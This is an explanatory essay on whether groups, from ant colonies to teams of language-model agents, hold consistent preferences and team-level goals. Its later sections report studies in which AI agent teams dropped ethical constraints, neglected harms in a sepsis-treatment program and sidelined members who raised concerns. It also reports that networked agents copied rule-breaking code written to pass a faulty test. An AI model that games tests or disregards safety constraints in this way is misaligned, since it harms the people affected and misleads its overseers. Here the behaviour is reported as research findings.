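An ant colony can be more consistent in its choices than its members are. *Temnothorax* ants live in tiny cavities, and when their nest is damaged, scouts search for a new one. Once enough scouts have gathered at a site, they carry their nestmates there. So a biologist can offer the same nests to a whole colony or to a single ant.

The usual test adds a *decoy*, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. The decoy should not change which of the original options a chooser with a stable utility function favors, but it does for many animals. For example, honeybees and hummingbirds that find two sources of nectar equally attractive can come to prefer one when a third, inferior source appears.

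Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a choice test that Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt ran on colonies of 50 to 200 acorn ants. Nest A had a dark interior, which ants like, but a large entrance that is hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. The 26 colonies split about equally between them, as the experimenters wanted, because a colony with no strong preference should be easy to sway. The experimenters then added decoys, one of which resembled B but was even brighter, making it worse than B in one respect and better in none. If colonies judged nests by comparison, this decoy should have led more of them to choose B, but the decoys had no effect on their choices.

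Taken alone, this is only moderately strong evidence. If 26 colonies had no preference, between 8 and 18 of them would choose A in about 97 percent of such experiments. If the decoy trials were of a similar size, a modest shift could have gone unnoticed. Edwards and Pratt's experiment also does not show whether a lone ant would have been fooled.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave isolated ants and intact colonies the same choice between two nests. Isolated ants switched their preference according to which unattractive decoy they had experienced, while colonies kept the same preference with or without a decoy. Because the decoys swayed isolated ants, weak decoys can't explain the colonies' consistency.

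Adding options also impairs the choices of lone ants more than those of colonies. Isolated *Temnothorax rugatulus* workers were much worse at picking a good nest when offered four good and four poor nests than when offered one of each, while whole colonies did equally well in both cases.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the lone ant. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) point out in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* that workers rarely make such decisions alone and did not evolve to do so. An isolated ant may therefore make mistakes that it does not make in its colony.

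### How a colony avoids the mistake

Averaging the ants' choices cannot explain why a colony resists a decoy that sways its individual ants, because voting removes random errors but strengthens an error that most voters share. For example, if a decoy makes each ant favor B with probability 0.6 and 101 ants vote independently, the majority picks B 98 percent of the time.

The colony's advantage seems to be that most of its ants never compare the sites because, according to Pratt, an ant in a colony typically knows only one. Suppose each scout finds one site, and half of those that find A or B accept it, while one in ten of those that find the decoy accept it. If 120 scouts split evenly between A and B, 30 accept each. With the decoy present, 40 scouts find each site, so 20 accept A, 20 accept B and 4 accept the decoy. A and B are still tied because no ant compared B with the worse decoy.

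*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) uses models to show that a simple rule could produce a colony's choice of nest site. Each scout has a threshold for site quality. It recruits nestmates if a site exceeds the threshold and otherwise keeps searching. Individual ants can compare sites, as *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* notes, but the colony's behavior does not require them to.

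Thresholds that differ between ants can also give a colony a ranking that no ant has. Suppose five workers accept any site of quality above 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 respectively. A site of quality 8 gets four acceptances and a site of quality 6 gets three, so the better site wins even though each worker only accepts or rejects sites. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) found evidence of this mechanism in another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*. Its colonies preferred the better of two options, and the workers' thresholds varied.

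Colonies chose better than lone ants when the two nests were hard to tell apart, but worse when one was much darker and the choice was easy. *Madness of Crowds* (Yong, 2013) reports that in the easy case, lone ants picked the darker nest 90 percent of the time and colonies at most about 80 percent. Recruitment may explain the colonies' lower score, since a few ants that accept the wrong nest bring others with them.

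Recruitment could even make a colony fail the consistency test in other conditions. In models of groups that choose by positive feedback, the best feedback strength depends on the number of options. Adding an option without changing the feedback strength can change the group's preference. The decoy experiments therefore support consistency only for this kind of nest choice.

### Three consistent voters

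Putting consistent members together can also create an inconsistency. Three friends are choosing where to go on holiday, and each has a clear ranking.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | Coast | Mountains | City |
| Jon | Mountains | City | Coast |
| Kay | City | Coast | Mountains |

Ida and Kay outvote Jon to choose the coast over the mountains. Ida and Jon outvote Kay to choose the mountains over the city, and Jon and Kay outvote Ida to choose the city over the coast. No utility function can rank the three places in a way that matches all these votes, which form a *majority cycle*. If the friends vote on two places and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the person who sets the order effectively chooses the holiday.

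If three voters rank three options at random, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 5.6 percent. The voters in the simulated countries avoided cycles because they voted on a single quantity. The friends could also avoid them by letting Ida decide everything. The group would then be consistent, but only because it had adopted Ida's goal, like a family in which one spouse makes all the decisions.

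Individual insects can also have cyclic, or intransitive, preferences. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* reports them in foraging wasps and in honeybees, which chose among artificial flowers ranging from short with weak nectar to long with strong nectar. A bee that prefers shorter flowers when the nectar is about equally strong, but stronger nectar when the difference is large, would choose each flower over the next longer one but the longest over the shortest.

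Majority voting would not fix this. Preferences over three options can cycle in only two directions, so if an odd number of voters all have cyclic preferences, the majority's preferences are cyclic too. The ant colonies do better because of how they divide up the work, not because there are many ants. Consistent members are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a consistent group, and a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

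### What a pass leaves open

A group's consistency is impressive only if random choices would have had a good chance of failing the test, and a short test is easy to pass at random. Someone who flips a coin to choose between each pair of three options avoids a cycle three times out of four. If they also choose at random from all three at once, and pass only if that choice is the option that won both its pairs, they pass one time in four.

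Even a demanding test leaves the usual ambiguity in utilities inferred from behavior. A pair that always plays (0, 0) when it can is as consistent as one that always plays (1, 1). Two devices that always output 1 also pass, as long as that option remains available.

A failure can also be misleading, because the test assumes that preferences stay fixed. *Ants adjust attribute weights according to prior experience* reports that *Temnothorax rugatulus* colonies gave more weight to a nest feature, such as entrance size or brightness, after living among nests that differed more in that feature. A colony tested before and after such experience could reverse its choice between the same two nests and fail the test, even though it had become better at choosing. To tell learning from incoherence, an experimenter would have to repeat the choices after the colony's experience had stopped changing.

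A choice also doesn't show how it was made. *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* (Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer, 2010) reports that a single ant that visits all the nests can make the same choice as a colony, although it is more prone to systematic errors. Decision times give some clue to how the two processes differ. According to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, lone ants take longer to move when two nests are similar than when they differ, whereas colonies take less time. The lone ants' delay is what one would expect if they were comparing the nests.

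## Teams of language-model agents

People who build teams of language-model agents usually write the goal into the members' instructions, or *prompts*. Ants have no written goal, and the self-trained Overcooked agents learned from a score without reading what it was for. A written goal is not enough to show that the team has that goal, because an agent can know what its team is for and still attend only to its own part. Agents that have never been told about each other can also end up working together.

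### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents try to guess whole numbers that added up to a hidden target. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1. They could not see each other's guesses and did not know how large the group was. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose ten agents each guess a number, and their guesses must add up to 57. If everyone guesses 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If everyone then guesses 6, the total is 60, which is too high. Agents who all react alike will alternate between these two totals. To reach 57, they have to behave differently from each other. For example, seven could move to 6 while three stay at 5.

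Riedl compared three kinds of prompt, with 200 groups for each. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do, which Riedl calls a theory-of-mind prompt. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly, but their patterns of guessing did.

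### Redundant and synergistic information

To describe these patterns, Riedl used *information decomposition*, which divides what several sources reveal about a target into parts. Two clocks that show the same time give *redundant* information, because either one would be enough. If only one witness saw a car's number plate, that witness has *unique* information. *Synergistic* information is available only from the sources together. For example, seeing one of two tossed coins does not help anyone guess whether the coins match, but seeing both settles it. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y,

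I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic,

where I is the *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the sources reduces uncertainty about the target.

In the guessing game, the target is what the group does next. Let V be the group's error, meaning its total minus the hidden number, and let Xₖ be member k's guess, adjusted for an equal share of the hidden number. One of Riedl's tests computes

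S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where the sum runs over all the members. A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' separate guesses do, even when their contributions are added up. Overlap between the members lowers the score, since the sum counts the same information several times.

Another test measures how well any three members' guesses together predict the group's next error. The table gives p-values; a small p-value means a result this strong would be unlikely if there were no effect.

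| Prompt | Is the synergy score above zero? | Do three members predict the next error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Yes (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | No (p = 0.97) |
| Personas | Yes (p = 7 × 10⁻⁷) | No (p = 0.85) |
| Personas and theory of mind | Yes (p = 0.02) | Yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

The evidence for synergy comes from pooling many groups. When Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own guesses, about 3.5 percent of groups passed the usual 5 percent significance threshold, no more than chance would produce.

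With the theory-of-mind prompt, the groups' behavior became more stable and predictable. But the behavior of three members predicted the next error no better than that of the best pair among them. Riedl therefore attributes the stability to alignment between pairs of agents rather than to anything that required three. Neither synergy nor redundancy by itself predicted success, but groups with more of both succeeded more often.

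Riedl and Rosas (2026) generalize this in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They propose calling a system's behavior emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Perfectly synchronized copies cannot meet this criterion because all their information is redundant.

### Is synergy necessary or sufficient for a team goal?

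A team can have a goal without any synergy. Suppose an experimenter randomly swaps the payoffs between rounds of the two-choice game, and a pair always finds the higher one. The pair plays (1, 1) under one payoff rule and (0, 0) under the other, so either member's choice reveals the other's. All the information is redundant, yet the pair behaves as a team-level goal predicts.

Synergy can also occur without a goal. Suppose one device flips a coin, and another outputs 1 if the two devices' last outputs matched and 0 otherwise. Those two outputs together determine the second device's next output, but neither alone helps predict it. The synergy is one bit, the maximum for a binary output, even though nothing in the system has a goal. Riedl notes that such structure also arises in simple systems and warns against treating it as evidence of sophisticated cognition.

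Synergy may even make a goal harder to maintain. Riedl and Rosas point out that synergistic information is fragile, because losing one part can destroy it, while redundant information is robust. A team that keeps pursuing its goal after losing a member will therefore often have members whose information overlaps. A positive synergy score does show that studying the members one at a time would miss part of how the group behaves.

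We can learn more about a team goal by comparing the group with a single decision-maker. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, ran the guessing game with feedback such as "too low by 25" in half the games. With that feedback, one player who controlled every guess could correct the total exactly and finish by the second round, and so could a team that had agreed in advance which member would make all the corrections. Human groups of two or three needed 4.3 rounds on average, and groups of ten or more needed 11.1. The best language-model groups needed 5.0 and 11.6. By this standard, neither the human groups nor the model groups acted as one agent controlling all the guesses.

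Human groups moved closer to a division of labor than language-model groups did. In large groups with numerical feedback, 19 percent of human players kept the same number throughout a game, which made the total easier for the others to correct. No language-model agent did this. A human group that was 20 short of the target typically raised its total by about 15, while a language-model group raised it by about 28 and overshot. Human groups also got faster from game to game, but most language-model groups did not. The models tested were older, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so newer models may coordinate better.

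### Working together without a common goal

Agents can also succeed jointly when each is pursuing only its own task. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave each of four agents an arithmetic problem and a place to store notes. Nobody told the agents that the others existed or that they shared the store. Two of the problems were halves of one calculation. In one run, an agent had to report the product of C_A and C_B. It could work out that C_B was 34, but only another agent could work out C_A. Both agents saved their own half, checked the store again, found the other half and answered 1,326.

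This worked in 49 of 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra, and in 47 of 50 when another researcher rebuilt the experiment. It never worked when each agent had a private store. The behavior also depended on one ordinary sentence in the prompt, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without that sentence, any agent read another's entry in only 1 of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50.

A member-level goal is enough to explain this, because an agent has reason to save its own intermediate result and to use any number that helps it answer. All four models that Abrahamsson and colleagues tested also used the missing number when the experimenters had put it in the store beforehand, so using it did not require a partner. A better test for a team goal would be to give only one of the agents a problem that needs the other's result. If the other agent saved a number it had no further use for,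 knowing that its teammate needed it, its own task would not explain why it did so.

Agents that do know about each other may coordinate because they make decisions in similar ways. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) reports that separate copies of one model, after exchanging rankings of their possible goals, could often settle conflicts compatibly without discussing them. Copies are likely to break ties in the same way, so they can follow a shared convention without having agreed on one. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite a study by Hayler and colleagues in which frontier agents coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. Swapping partners exposes the same weakness in trained teams.

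In simulated physical tasks, *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) found that agents coordinated better when they had information about their partner's current state, but that asking them to anticipate the partner did not reliably help further. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into a much larger group of about 1,200 agents that ran in separate sandboxes and acted jointly.

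### More effective and less ethical

The strongest apparent case for a team-level goal comes from teams that behave worse than their members do alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a program for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

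A language model graded the proposals on business value and on adherence to the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For the software, Shen and colleagues measured results such as costs and missed sepsis cases. The table shows how much a team's score differed from a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business score, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Claude Opus 4.5 |
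|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

Single agents refused more requests than teams did, and a refusal could earn a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, about 78 percent of the consultancy gap remained. Human raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical. However, the gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 on two of the three kinds of task and appeared in only a few scenarios with GPT models, so it is not a general property of teams.

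One reading is that the team had acquired a goal of profit that no member would have pursued alone. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored some agents who raised ethical concerns and then stopped emailing them, as if the team were protecting its goal. The other reading is that managers divided the work into narrow sub-tasks and left out the ethical constraints. An agent that needs cost figures has an ordinary reason to email whoever supplies them. Shen and colleagues favor this explanation because agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as web searches, did them without raising any.

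*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test. In its version of the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The instructions require a program that catches at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000. No program can do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else brings the average to $1,445.

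A manager and eight programmers, all running on Claude Mythos Preview, built programs that caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. On the news recommender, the same model's team and single agent differed by only 3 points in safety score, the smallest gap among the five models. Such a large difference between tasks is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for teams to acquire a profit goal.

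Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents' programs than for teams' programs. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points. These three behaviors therefore statistically account for 84 percent of the original difference. They call the pattern *diffusion of responsibility*, in which agents leave a problem alone because it lies outside their part of the work.

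| | If the team has a goal of profit | If narrow sub-tasks drop constraints | What happened in the sepsis task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the finished program | Common, because costs need checking too | Rare, because it is nobody's job | Less common than with a single agent |
| Asking reviewers to check the whole system for safety | Little effect | Should help | No reliable improvement |
| Giving one programmer responsibility for safety and power to change any file | Others may work around it | Should help | Helped with most models, especially together with a written safety document |

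The teams rarely tested their programs, which is good evidence against the view that they were pursuing profit, since a team that wanted low costs would also need to know what its program did. But narrow sub-tasks are only part of the explanation, because reviewers told to consider the entire system did not reliably help. These reviewers could ask for changes but not make them, so authority may matter as well as attention. The safety lead's success is weaker evidence than it appears, because a programmer who can change every file can impose safety on a team regardless of what the team was pursuing before.

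The statistical analysis also has limits. The language model used to detect the three behaviors had access to each program's final results, although it had to support its judgments with quotations. On the recommender, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Swapping the roles of the two goals would distinguish the interpretations more clearly. An experimenter could write safety into every sub-task and mention the budget only to the manager. Teams that drop whatever the sub-tasks omit should then overspend, while teams that have a goal of profit should still find ways to save money.

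### Cheating that spreads

Bad behavior can also spread through a group whose members act separately. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule against tailoring code to the tests. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw its six neighbors' latest code, and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

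This comparison alone does not prove that agents copied each other, since cheaters may cluster on problems that make cheating easy. Vaid's experiments with planted records are more convincing because they change only what an agent sees. In these experiments, 96 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna agents copied a cheat labeled as accepted in the record. The share fell to 68 percent when the record had an extra line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance.

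The agents submitted their own code, and each submission passed or failed separately, so cheating could serve a member's goal without serving any common one. Several other results fit imitation by individual members better than a team goal:

- When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.
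- On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, against 32 percent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.
- In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

The cheating mostly occurred only when the record or conversation that had prompted it was present. A team that had adopted a goal of passing tests at any cost should have carried that goal into the next problem. The cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat.

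Vaid suggests that an agent that sees a cheat accepted takes it as permission and also learns a method that works. Both explanations concern what a single agent learns by observation, so neither requires a team.

### Which member is responsible?

When a team does something harmful, an investigator may want to know which member to blame. A common method is to change one member and see how the result changes. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answer depends on how she changes the member, which combinations of other members she considers, and what result she measures.

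*Leave-one-out* attribution removes one agent from the full team and measures how much the team's score drops. A difference reward makes the same subtraction when its default is the agent's absence. The *Shapley value* is the average amount an agent adds to the team's score when it joins, taken over every order in which the team could be assembled.

| | Leave-one-out, for each agent | Shapley value, for each agent |
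|---|---|---|
| Either agent can do the job alone | 0 | 5 |
| The job needs both agents | 10 | 5 |

Lu and colleagues found that leave-one-out and Shapley values gave different results for an office-task team in which two agents had the same role. Leave-one-out gave most of the agents almost no credit, while Shapley values also reflected what they could do in smaller teams. In most of the other tests, the two methods ranked agents similarly, and leave-one-out took much less computation.

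An agent's measured importance also depends on how investigators change the team. In teams with a coordinator, a few indispensable roles held most of the importance when investigators removed agents, but importance was spread more evenly when they replaced the model behind each agent. To save money, some investigators ask a language model to predict what would happen without a member. On one planning benchmark, these predictions differed from the actual results in 30 to 52 percent of cases.

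Lu and colleagues ranked the members of a team of medical advisers by their effect on diagnostic accuracy and by their effect on ethical reasoning, and the two rankings were almost opposite. Replacing the model behind the Specialist slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score more than any other replacement. Replacing the models behind three members raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points with no loss of accuracy, while removing three members lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

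None of these numbers shows whether a goal belongs to the team or to one of its members. A coordinator may get a high score because the team cannot run without it, but a power supply would score high for the same reason, and it has no goal. Leave-one-out can also miss a failure that no single member caused. In the sepsis teams, all the programmers neglected the same test, and removing any one of them would probably not lead the others to run it.

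### Measuring a team's goal-directedness

A more direct approach would be to score a team's performance against its capabilities, as *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does for single models. In one of its tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. It can take any number of noisy measurements of each block. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a height when that is its only task. They then simulate the towers it could build with that accuracy.

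Most models fell short of their own capabilities on this task. They took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds evidence from a model's internal representations, but again for a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest combining such measures with their test for collective agents, but nobody appears to have applied the measures to a team yet.

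The block task would be a good place to start. Suppose there are five blocks, with heights drawn uniformly at random between 5 and 10 centimeters. One agent measures the blocks and another builds a tower from two of them. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimeters, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5. The experimenter would first test each agent alone on its own part, and test how accurately the two can pass numbers to each other. Suppose they do all of this almost perfectly, so the team could average about 17.5 centimeters.

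Now suppose a manager asks for measurements of only three blocks. The measurer reports them correctly, and the builder stacks the two tallest of the three, for an average of 16.25. The team's score is

(16.25 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.5,

although each member has done its assigned part perfectly. A low team score with high member scores would be the pattern that narrow sub-tasks produce.

A high team score would not show whether the goal belongs to the team or to its members, so the experimenter would then need interventions like those for trained teams. She could tell only the measurer that the client now wants the shortest tower, and see whether the information reaches the builder. She could also give the agents two building methods, each of which works only if both use it, and then make the one they are not using the better one.

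| Result | Most natural reading |
|---|---|
| High member scores, low team score | Each member pursues its own sub-task |
| High team score, but the measurer keeps the news to itself | A routine, or members who attend only to their own parts |
| High team score, and the measurer passes the news on, but the agents stay with the worse method | Members who each pursue the tower but cannot coordinate a change |
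| High team score, and the agents also switch methods together | Evidence for a team-level goal |

The experimenter should vary the prompts, because an agent told to "pass on any news from the client" may do so even if it has no goal concerning the tower. She should also repeat the test with messages blocked and with members that run on different models. If copies of one model switch methods together without messages but mixed teams do not, the copies' success may depend on their tendency to make the same choices.
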